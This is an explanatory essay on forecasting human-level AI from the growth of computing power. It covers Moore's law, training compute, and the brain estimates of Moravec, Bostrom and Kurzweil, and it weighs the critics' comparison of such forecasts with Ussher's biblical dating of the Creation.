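# Dating human-level machine intelligence from the growth of computing power, and the comparison with biblical chronology

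## What a hardware forecast is and what is in dispute

A hardware forecast is an attempt to date the arrival of human-level machine intelligence from the growth of computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computing the human brain does, extends the past growth of computers forward, and finds the year in which computers would match the brain. Some forecasters have used this method since the 1970s, often concluding that machines will think in the 2020s because computers will match the brain's computing power then.

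Critics compare the hardware forecast to biblical chronology, which adds up the generations in Genesis to a few thousand years and concludes that the world is that old. The best-known result, published in 1650 by the Irish archbishop James Ussher, dates the Creation to 4004 BC. Such a chronology goes wrong in inferring the age of the world from Genesis, not in the addition. The critics suspect that the date of human-level machine intelligence likewise can't be inferred from the growth of computing power, even if the calculations are correct.

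### Computing power and its price

Computing power is the number of basic operations a machine can do per second. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which Our World in Data, a website that publishes research statistics, equates with one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Older forecasts use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. A forecaster also needs a threshold, the amount of computing power he or she considers enough for human-level intelligence. This usually comes from an estimate of the brain's computing power. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter reports in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that several ways of estimating it give between 10^15 and 10^16 operations per second.

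With a threshold in hand, the rest is short. Write T for the threshold, C for computing power now, and D for the time that computing power takes to double:

hardware date = present year + D × log₂(T ÷ C)

A machine with a thousandth of the threshold is about ten doublings short, because 2^10 is 1,024. If computing power doubles every two years, the hardware date is twenty years away; if it doubles every 18 months, fifteen. Because the date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, moderate errors in the threshold have a limited effect. With a two-year doubling time, a forecaster who sets the threshold ten times too low gets a date about six and a half years too early. But Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found much less agreement about the brain than Hutter did. The estimates he had seen differed by many orders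 of magnitude, and an error of six orders of magnitude moves the date by about forty years.

The date also depends on whose computer the forecaster has in mind, because a government laboratory can afford a given amount of computing long before a household can. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) expected supercomputers to be powerful enough within about a decade, but cheap machines only in the 2020s. Many forecasts therefore track price-performance, the computing power that a fixed sum such as 1,000 dollars buys.

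### Moore's law

Forecasters most often extend Moore's law, which began as a remark about manufacturing costs. In 1965 Gordon Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, or chips, which carry many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost per component until defects ruin so many chips that the cost rises again. At any given time, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) estimated that number at about 50 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. He extended the trend for ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975.

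Moore had little data on which to base his forecast. Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, counts only four real data points in the original graph, one for each year from 1962 to 1965, plus a point for 1959 that stood for a single transistor. The forecast still came close. Chris Mack, a specialist in chip manufacturing, notes in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that by 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded, was preparing memory chips with some 32,000 components. The number of components had grown roughly five-hundredfold, to half of what Moore had predicted.

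In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. Together they accounted for a 640-fold increase, but total growth was about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to what he called cleverness, mostly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted surface left, and he thought cleverness could yield at most another factor of four. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

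The annual doubling slowed at once. The new memories failed as products because stray radiation from their packaging corrupted the data. A forecast that assumed continued annual doubling from 1975 would have been about a thousand times too high by 1995.

Strictly, "Moore's law" means the two-year doubling, but people have used the name for much else. Ethan Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, describes it as a series of different laws that replaced one another while keeping the reputation of the first. Once microprocessors became important, people began to measure progress by speed as well as by component counts, and a popular version had chip performance doubling every 18 months. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, remarked that the term had come to cover "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that makes a straight line on a logarithmic graph.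 Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalls that extrapolating one of his trend lines gave silicon wafers 57 inches across by the year 2000, though the largest in use when he wrote were about 12 inches.

The loose usage matters because a hardware forecast depends on operations per second per dollar, while Moore counted components. For decades the difference mattered little, because smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper and used less power. According to IEEE Spectrum, that stopped in the early 2000s, when transistors became so small that current leaked through them even when they were off. From then on, shrinking them mainly made them cheaper. A forecaster can therefore be right that component counts will keep doubling and still be wrong about the speed of computers.

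The line held for so long partly because chipmakers used it as a timetable. Moore describes how firms noticed that a new generation of technology was arriving every three years and moved to every two to get ahead of their rivals. This is a reason to trust the trend while the industry can afford to keep to it, but not to expect the same regularity from research that has no such timetable. Physical limits are probably remote. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper from 2025, cites a calculation that an 18-month doubling could not continue past 2250. Moore worried more about money. In 1995 he pointed out that a production tool that cost about $12,000 in 1968 would soon cost $12 million.

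### Training compute

Recent forecasts often use training compute instead of computing power. Today's AI models acquire their abilities in training, during which a computer runs through a very large number of examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, measured in FLOP, while computing power is the number of operations a computer can perform per second, measured in FLOP/s. The two are easy to confuse because their units look so similar.

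Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a simple way to count the operations used to train a model. It adds the operations needed to run one example through the model to those needed to work out the corrections, then multiplies the sum by the number of times this happens. For GPT-3, the OpenAI language model of 2020, the total was about 10^23. A commenter on the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* compared this total with the brain's computing. If the brain does 10^16 operations per second, it would need 10 million seconds, or a little over 100 days, to do as many.

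Training compute has grown much faster than Moore's law. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a doubling time of five to six months for the leading models between 2010 and 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a similar rate, four- to sixfold growth a year since 2010. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, amounts to only about 1.4-fold growth a year. Better chips alone cannot account for the difference. A company can also buy more chips and run them for longer, so anyone who extends this curve is forecasting budgets as well as technology.

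### When the hardware exists and when a machine thinks

A hardware forecast can predict the year computers will reach the threshold (the hardware date), or it can claim that a machine will think in that year or soon after (the arrival date). The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made the first kind of claim in the essay *2006* (2007). Supercomputers then had about 1 percent of the brain's raw power by common estimates, and computers were getting roughly a thousand times faster per decade. He concluded that the supercomputers of 2031 would have 10,000 "brain powers", and he classed this among the trivial predictions. It is fairly trivial as a claim about hardware, and becomes bold only when somebody adds that the machines of 2031 will therefore be intelligent.

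"Think" also needs a definition. Human-level machine intelligence means a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a typical person. Muehlhauser proposed a stricter test for a closely related idea. The machine must match the median paid worker in 95 percent of the occupations on the official US list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He noted that by the time a machine passed in the last required occupation, it would probably be far beyond human ability in many of the others. Few forecasters are nearly this exact, so two people could watch the same machines improve and put the arrival date years apart.

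The hardware date is also the arrival date only if the hardware is both necessary and sufficient for human-level machine intelligence. Suppose a household wants to bake bread and its oven will be delivered on Thursday. If the oven is necessary, there will be no bread before Thursday. But the bread may come later, because the oven is not sufficient. Somebody still has to make the dough and know how long to bake it.

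If brain-level computing is necessary for human-level intelligence, the hardware date is the earliest possible arrival date; if it is sufficient, the hardware date is the latest. A forecaster needs both conditions to hold, at least approximately, to get a single year from the method. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* traces optimism about human-level machines to the belief that a single computer will match the brain's raw power within 20 to 30 years and that "software will not lag far behind". The first part of this belief comes from a measured trend, but that trend doesn't support the second part, which claims that brain-level computing is sufficient, allowing for a short delay.

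Critics tend to dispute that the hardware is sufficient for human-level intelligence, and most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken with expected software to be the bottleneck. But the hardware may not be necessary either. Muehlhauser points out that good algorithms can make up for weak hardware, and vice versa. If the brain produces intelligence inefficiently, machines could reach human level before the hardware date, so the forecast would not even give a lower limit on the date.

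### Where the disagreement lies

There are four positions on the method. Some forecasters think the hardware date is a good guide, because researchers will find the software soon after they have machines powerful enough to run it. Some critics think it is no better than biblical dating, because careful arithmetic cannot produce an answer that the source does not contain. Others think the method becomes useful once the forecaster allows for uncertainty and for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that need less computing for the same performance. Still others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), think computing power matters but cannot be used to derive a date, because nobody knows how much is enough for human-level machine intelligence.

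Much of the dispute is about logic, but the camps also disagree on two questions of fact. One is whether more computing power brings more intelligence. If it does, hardware growth is at least evidence about the pace of AI, even for someone who rejects every estimate of the brain's computing power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls scaling up computation "a critical driver of AI capability". That judgement does not give a date for human-level AI, and it is compatible with every position except perhaps the biblical comparison.

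The other question is how the forecasts have turned out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the record of AI forecasters "underwhelming" and cites a study of 95 predictions made before 2015, which found a marked tendency to predict that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast. This is a poor sign for AI forecasting, but the study covered AI predictions in general, and the hardware forecasts among them may have done better or worse than the rest.

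## The case for dating machine intelligence by computing power

Alan Turing made an early forecast of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), but he thought programming would be the hard part. He expected that in about fifty years programmers would get a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits to pass for a person in conversation. His standard for passing was fairly low, since it required only that an average interrogator have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questions. Turing trusted engineers to supply the memory. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years could finish the programming if they threw nothing away.

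Later forecasters attributed the difficulty to hardware. In the 1970s Hans Moravec was programming a camera-guided vehicle to steer around obstacles, and each picture took several minutes to process. Testing a change to the program often took tens of pictures, and therefore hours, he wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). Many promising ideas would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower. He concluded that the computers were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford and one of the founders of AI, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls a joke that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

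Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but builders such as Samuel Langley, with his steam-powered aircraft, struggled because their engines gave too little power for their weight. It was easier to refine the theory of lift once people had some experience with bad aeroplanes. "With enough power anything will fly," Moravec wrote. Researchers with fast computers could likewise try crude methods and see which were worth improving, while those with slow computers had to search for efficient methods that might not exist.

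### An early calculation

The time left until the hardware date, when machines will have enough computing power, is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the time each one takes. The doubling time therefore matters a great deal. A machine that is a thousand times too slow needs about ten doublings, which take 15 years at 18 months each but 25 years at two and a half years each.

Moravec's 1978 essay estimated a shortfall of this size. He put human equivalence at about a million times the power of the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, and reached that figure in two ways. First, he estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a whole image of a million points, while the PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation. Second, he calculated how much information 40 billion neurons could generate if each could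 switch on or off every millisecond, and compared the result with the same measure for the computer.

Moravec needed a million small machines, each somewhat weaker than the PDP-10, for a million dollars. They cost about $1,000 each in quantity, so that sum bought only a thousand. The price of an electronic switch had been falling tenfold every five years, but Moravec expected a mass market for processors to bring a hundredfold fall in the next five years, after which the usual rate would resume. Prices would therefore fall a thousandfold in ten years, with computing power per dollar doubling every year, and the necessary hardware would be available for a million dollars around 1988. At the historical rate, a thousandfold fall would have taken fifteen years.

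### From the retina to the whole brain

By 1998 Moravec had a more careful estimate. It starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The optic nerve carries a million signals out of the retina, each of which marks an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so to match the retina a computer must perform

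1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, Moravec reasoned, a computer needs 100 million MIPS to match it, or 10^14 instructions per second.

This method does not require knowing how neurons compute. In the exchange that Hanson (1998) opened in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, one reader objected that tiny tubes inside each neuron might also compute. Moravec replied that he had started from the whole retina and its output, so his figure already included any computing the tubes did.

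The method assumes good software. Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each one 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that imitate the combined work of about a thousand neurons. His threshold is therefore the computing power that would be enough for someone who already knew how to write such programs.

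The estimate also depends on the step from the retina to the whole brain. Anders Sandberg, another commentator, pointed out that the retina is a flat, highly optimised structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. His rough count was 10^16 signals per second between groups of neurons in the cortex, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec thought that counting signals was a poor way to measure computing, since the result matters and "not the fuss in doing it". He admitted that the retina might be untypical, but didn't know in which direction. It has to be thin and transparent, and vision is important for survival, so evolution may have packed more computing into it than into other tissue. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so it may have the better design.

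Moravec offered two checks on the result, and neither is very strong. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, the usual ratio in computers, but the figure of one byte per synapse is a guess. The other check was chess. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it matched a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth might have seemed plausible too.

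Moravec measured the growth of computing power by plotting the price-performance of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The computing power that $1,000 bought rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. It doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and apparently every 12 months by the late 1990s. Moravec knew that engineers were predicting an end to this growth. They had also predicted one in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip approached three micrometres. The industry then overcame every obstacle they had listed, often with solutions that research laboratories had developed years earlier.

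The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the threshold, and Moravec expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he did not expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Machines with human abilities would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. At the pace of the late 1990s, that would happen in the 2020s.

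### Whether programs had improved with the machines

The hardware date is a guide to the arrival of intelligence only if programs improve when computers do. Moravec argued that they had, wherever researchers actually got the faster computers. In robot vision he could match each tenfold increase in speed with a new ability:

| Computing power | What a robot vision program could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot |
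| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find objects in clutter |

Researchers had demonstrated the last of these on computers of about 10 MIPS, which took an hour or so over the task.

Faster machines also changed how people wrote programs. At the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, programs for reading printed text relied on letter features that programmers had built by hand. Above 100 MIPS, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition programs also began to learn from examples. Sphinx II, a 1992 program from Carnegie Mellon University, learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recorded speech.

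Moravec had to explain why AI had made little visible progress between 1960 and 1990 while computers became 100,000 times more powerful. He argued that AI researchers had not been using those computers. In the 1950s they had the largest machines of the day. As money grew scarcer and research groups multiplied, they moved to machines that cost a few million dollars, then to $100,000 ones, and by the mid-1980s to $10,000 workstations. Throughout, they had about 1 MIPS to work with, which Moravec rated as barely insect power. By 1990, 1 MIPS cost only $1,000, and researchers had no need to move to still cheaper machines. The power available to a single AI program then doubled every year, to 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. During those years, programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country.

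Computer companies lent their best machines to chess for the publicity, even in the decades when other artificial intelligence research had little computing power. Chess programs improved steadily, from beginner's level in 1956 to world champion in 1997, while the rest of the field was stuck. This is about the best evidence in the paper, but it doesn't isolate the effect of computing power. By Moravec's own account, the chess programs also needed "a handful of good ideas", and chess suits a machine that wins by examining enormous numbers of moves.

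The economist Robin Hanson made a related complaint. He said progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, which many AI researchers had long avoided because they thought computer speed limited progress there. They had instead gone into fields where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and Hanson said Moravec had shown no link between speed and progress in those fields. Moravec replied that these colleagues had made a giant mistake in trying to skim intelligence off the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that most of intelligence was unconscious and required "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether that knowledge would accumulate as fast as the hardware improved. Moravec did not answer directly, but said that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances" and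 that bigger systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet managed.

### What Moravec predicted in *Mind Children*

Readers still disagree about the forecast in Moravec's first book. In Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which is partly an imaginary dialogue, a character called Moravec says in 1988 that "strong AI" will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts". Several commenters on the essay objected that Moravec never said this, and some gave his date as 2028.

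In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion (10^13) operations per second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would have that much power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. The 2010 date therefore refers to hardware, and to a machine that few AI researchers could have hoped to use.

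Moravec would have dated machine intelligence to the first supercomputer with human-level power if he had expected somebody to devote such a machine to AI. According to his 2004 account, he had once expected this, and in 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could reach human-level power in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he hoped for a supercomputer in about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s "even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely", and he then decided to write the book. His recollection is not accurate in every detail, since he recalls the book promising the necessary power in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, while the book gives $1,000 and 2030. But his account fits the book's attention to cheap machines.

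He also dated machine intelligence, though less exactly than the hardware. He forecasts human equivalence in forty years, which means 2028. In the context of the price curve, the phrase could refer to the power of a personal computer as well as to its intelligence. A few pages later he describes a robot that will work alongside people in half a century, with reasoning far better than a human's and perception and movement about as good. That is clearly a forecast of human-level machine intelligence by around 2038. The fairest reading is therefore that he expected the cheap hardware at about 2030 and the intelligent machine at the same time or within the following decade.

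Moravec's later texts give different intervals between the two events. In 1998 he told a commentator that he was happy to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020", which leaves no interval. The paper under discussion estimated that machines would need another half century to match people in movement, hand-eye coordination and social life. In the 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he put machines that rival human intelligence at 2050. He also changed his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1988 he had scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, but in the 1990s he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the threshold tenfold, but the hardware date hardly moved because computing had become cheaper faster than he had expected.

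### Bostrom's range and Kurzweil's dates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave a range for the threshold in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. He was writing about superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, but he expected it to follow soon after human-level machines, so he had to date those first.

He set the upper end of the range by assuming that a computer must simulate every neuron separately. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with some 5,000 synapses each, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, of perhaps 5 bits each. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise. He took the lower end, 10^14, from Moravec.

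The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about six doublings short of the lower threshold and sixteen short of the upper one. With a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, the formula gives 2004 to 2007 for the lower threshold and 2014 to 2022 for the upper. Bostrom's dates are slightly later, 2004 to 2008 and 2015 to 2024. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines. He also thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and the dates for the upper threshold are further off than that.

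In the paper's abstract, Bostrom promised a case for superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century". He explained in a 2008 postscript that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that one could also make a case against. Although he had worked out the hardware dates in detail, he put the overall probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more confident. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second, or 2 × 10^16, based on brain regions that researchers had already simulated. He expected a $1,000 computer to match that by around 2020, and people to have largely mastered the software by 2029. His threshold is 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure, but his date is no later, so he must have expected computing power to grow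 faster. He plotted 49 machines from the 20th century and found that the doubling time, which was three years until 1950, had shrunk to two years and then to one. He thought Moore's law would end around 2019 but that other technologies, such as chips with thousands of layers, would continue the growth. He attributed the acceleration to a general law of evolutionary processes, in which each advance helps to produce the next.

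People often confuse Kurzweil's 2029 date with 2045, his date for the "singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability. The 2045 date comes from a separate calculation in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs. In this calculation, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world will by then spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new computers will add about 10^26 calculations per second, which is also Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined. He did not think this would be enough for a singularity. By the mid-2040s, however, $1,000 alone will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and one year's production will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

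The rise from 10^17 to 10^26 takes thirty doublings. For these to fit between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, computing power per dollar would have to double every five or six months, about twice as fast as the fastest rate on Kurzweil's historical graph. The sources also disagree on the starting point. The magazine article predicts that the average personal computer will equal 1,000 brains by 2029, which would be 2 × 10^19 calculations per second, 200 times the book's estimate of what $1,000 will buy a few years later. AI Impacts found no reason why the break should come at a billion times human capacity rather than at equal capacity. At most, the billionfold level might give the latest date by which something disruptive should have happened.

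### How the software would follow

None of these forecasters thought hardware was enough. Kurzweil's article calls processing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence and describes the software as more important. Bostrom wrote that superintelligence "requires software as well as hardware". Moravec came closest to treating hardware as sufficient, but he too was sure that if somebody gave a few researchers enormous computers overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". Each of them therefore needed a reason to think the software would arrive at about the same time as the hardware.

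Kurzweil expected brain scanning to make the software possible. Researchers could freeze a brain, slice it very thinly and record every neuron and connection, and later perhaps send microscopic robots through the blood vessels of a living brain. Engineers would then copy the design. He expected complete maps of all the relevant details by the third decade of the century. He compared the task to the Human Genome Project, which had looked hopeless at the speeds of the 1980s but finished on time because sequencing speed doubled every year. In the book he wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was also doubling every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts noted that Kurzweil showed knowledge of the brain was growing quickly in some sense, but did not measure how many years of progress were still needed. Nobody can therefore tell from his argument whether the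 software would be ready when the hardware was.

Bostrom's argument relied on machines that learn, with neuroscience showing how learning works. To learn as a child does, a machine would need a rich supply of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could already provide, a few learning rules and a suitable initial structure. He saw the main risk in the initial structure, because if human abilities depended on a vast amount of inborn wiring, researchers would have to work out all of it. He thought the evidence suggested otherwise. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Much of the cortex thus seems to be general-purpose tissue that organises itself in response to input, and if so,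 there may be fairly little for neuroscientists to discover. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that they would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012. He also doubted backpropagation, a method of correcting a network's connections after each error, because it seemed to scale badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use backpropagation to train the largest language models.

Moravec expected commercial pressure to drive most of the progress. The user of a desktop computer can handle the hard parts of a problem, but a robot has to see and move for itself, so any improvement in perception or common sense makes it easier to sell. He imagined four decades of robot development that would roughly retrace 400 million years of vertebrate evolution, with each stage funding the next. He hoped for robots with the competence of a lizard by 2010. In an interview reported by the Chinese business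 site Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), Moravec said he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that programmers write for particular functions, and had not foreseen networks that develop their abilities from data.

These three routes make a stronger case together than any one of them does alone. They are partly independent, so the software could still come if one of them failed. More important, cheaper computing speeds up all three. With more computing, brain scanners can produce sharper images, learning programs can work through more examples, and engineers can test ideas in minutes instead of days. On this view, hardware sets the earliest possible date and also helps people find the software. A hardware forecaster can therefore admit that programming is harder than building computers and still expect the software and hardware to be ready fairly close together.

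The human brain gives some further support. Evolution produced it without any understanding, and engineers can copy from the result. In his reply to Hanson, Moravec estimated that this took no more than 10^18 survival experiments. The genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons individually, so most of the brain's detailed organisation must come from growth and learning. The failures of early AI may also reveal little about how hard the software is, because the computers may have been too weak to test it. When the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch objected that speed was only one necessary condition, Moravec asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is about a thousand times smaller than a human's, while the computers of early AI, by his estimate, fell short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million.

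The case lacks a measure of how much trial and error the software would take. Moravec tried to supply one with a simple model in which a thousand researchers each start with a 100-MIPS computer, computing power per dollar doubles every year, and AI with full human performance needs 100 million MIPS. They succeed in about year 20. If their employer fires half of them and spends the savings on computers for the rest, the hardware is ready a year earlier. With only ten researchers left, each with a machine that costs $10 million a year, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then. Hanson replied that Moravec still had to specify how many trials AI needs, what each one costs, and how quickly a given number of researchers with given machines can complete them. He added that if adding workers caused no inefficiency, the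 best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough.

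## The case that such dating resembles biblical chronology

Hanson complained that some of the numbers in Moravec's model were missing. The comparison with biblical chronology is a harsher criticism because it implies that better numbers would not help. Whether the comparison is fair depends partly on how the chronologists worked, and they were more careful than their reputation suggests.

### How scholars dated the Creation

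Genesis 5 lists ten generations from Adam to Noah, with each man's age when he fathered the next in line. Adam had Seth at 130, Seth had Enosh at 105, and so on down to Lamech, who had Noah at 182. The time from the Creation to the Flood is the sum of these nine ages and Noah's age when the Flood came, which was 600. Methuselah's lifespan of 969 years isn't added, because most of it overlaps with the lives of his descendants.

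The result depends on which ancient version of Genesis the reader uses. The versions include the standard Hebrew text, a Hebrew text that the Samaritans handed down, and a Greek translation that the eastern churches followed.

| Age at fatherhood | Hebrew | Samaritan | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 130 | 130 | 230 |
| Seth | 105 | 105 | 205 |
| Enosh | 90 | 90 | 190 |
| Kenan | 70 | 70 | 170 |
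| Mahalalel | 65 | 65 | 165 |
| Jared | 162 | 62 | 162 |
| Enoch | 65 | 65 | 165 |
| Methuselah | 187 | 67 | 167 |
| Lamech | 182 | 53 | 188 |
| Noah's age at the Flood | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Years from Creation to Flood | 1,656 | 1,307 | 2,242 |

For six of the nine fathers, the Greek text gives an age exactly 100 years higher than the Hebrew text does. In *Biblical Chronology*, the Hebrew scholar Barr (1987) thinks somebody may have raised the figures on purpose, though this can't be proved. Many Jews lived in Egypt, where people took pride in the age of their civilisation, and a longer chronology showed that the Jewish scriptures went back further than anyone else's records.

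The Greek figures also contain a mistake. If Methuselah fathered Lamech at 167 and lived 969 years, he died 14 years after the Flood, although he was not on the ark. The historian Josephus counts 2,262 years from creation to the Flood instead of 2,242. His total fits if Methuselah was 187 when Lamech was born, as in the Hebrew text, which puts his death six years before the Flood. A careful reader could find such a mistake by checking the figures against each other, but a list that passed every such check could still be wrong about the age of the world.

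Genesis 11 continues the genealogy from Noah's son Shem to Abraham. James Ussher, working from the Hebrew text, counted 2,082 years from the Creation to Abraham's departure for Canaan. The Bible gives no unbroken line of fathers with ages after that, so he had to use intervals that it mentions in passing. He took 430 years from Abraham's departure to the Exodus from Egypt and 480 from the Exodus to the founding of Solomon's temple. He had to decide which period the 430 years covered. Barr takes the number to mean the length of Israel's stay in Egypt alone, which would make the world about two centuries older.

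The next period, from the temple to the Babylonian captivity, was the most difficult. The reigns of the kings of Judah add up to 430 years but don't fit well with those in the neighbouring kingdom of Israel. Ussher supposed that some kings had ruled jointly with their successors, which reduced the total to 424 years.

To convert this sequence into BC dates, the chronologist must tie it to an event recorded outside the Bible. Ussher used the accession of the Babylonian king Amel-Marduk, which the Second Book of Kings places in the thirty-seventh year of a Judaean king's captivity. He used Babylonian, Greek and Roman sources to date the accession to 562 BC, then counted back to 4004 BC for the Creation. Ohio State University's *James Ussher's Date of the Creation* points out that he did much more than trace the Bible's genealogies.

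Ussher was not eccentric in dating the Creation. Martin Luther dated it to 3960 BC and Johannes Kepler to 3992 BC. According to Barr, Isaac Newton never doubted that scholars could know the date. Nearly all scholars who dated the Creation placed it between 6000 and 3500 BC. Cambridge University Library's *The date of the world’s beginning* records that printers put Ussher's dates in the margins of English Bibles from 1701. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould rejected Ussher's date completely, but in *Fall in the House of Ussher* he called the chronology "an honorable effort for its time" and thought Ussher represented the best scholarship of his day. He objected to people who ridicule Ussher by standards that nobody had in 1650.

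If Gould is right, carelessness can't explain Ussher's error, and the results support him. Ussher dated the fall of the kingdom of Judah to 588 BC, and Barr dates the destruction of the temple to 586 BC, so Ussher was only about two years out where he had outside records. For the beginning of the world he had only Genesis. *Creation, Chaos, Time* (Luminet 2016) gives the age of the Universe as 13.8 billion years, more than two million times Ussher's figure. Ussher took the same care over both dates, but nobody who wrote Genesis could have known when the world began, whereas the reigns of the kings of Judah could have been known to the people who wrote about them.

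### Matching the parts

Someone who applies this to AI can match the two calculations piece by piece:

| | Biblical chronology | Hardware forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The genealogies in Genesis | The past growth of computing power |
| Length of one step | A father's age at the birth of his son | The doubling time |
| Fixed point | The accession of Amel-Marduk in 562 BC | A present-day machine of known speed |
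| End of the count | Adam | The brain estimate |
| Conclusion | The world began in the week of Adam's creation | A machine thinks once computing power matches the brain |

The two methods match well in the first three rows. The chronologist counts generations back from a datable king, and the forecaster counts doublings of computing power forward from a datable computer. Anyone can check the addition, which is usually right in both cases.

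The resemblance is weaker for the end point of the count. Adam is the first person in the genealogy, so the chronologist finds both the steps and the end point in one book. A forecaster takes the steps from computer prices but has to get the end point from neuroscience. Computer prices contain no information about brains, so the forecaster must also assume that a machine becomes intelligent by matching the brain's operations.

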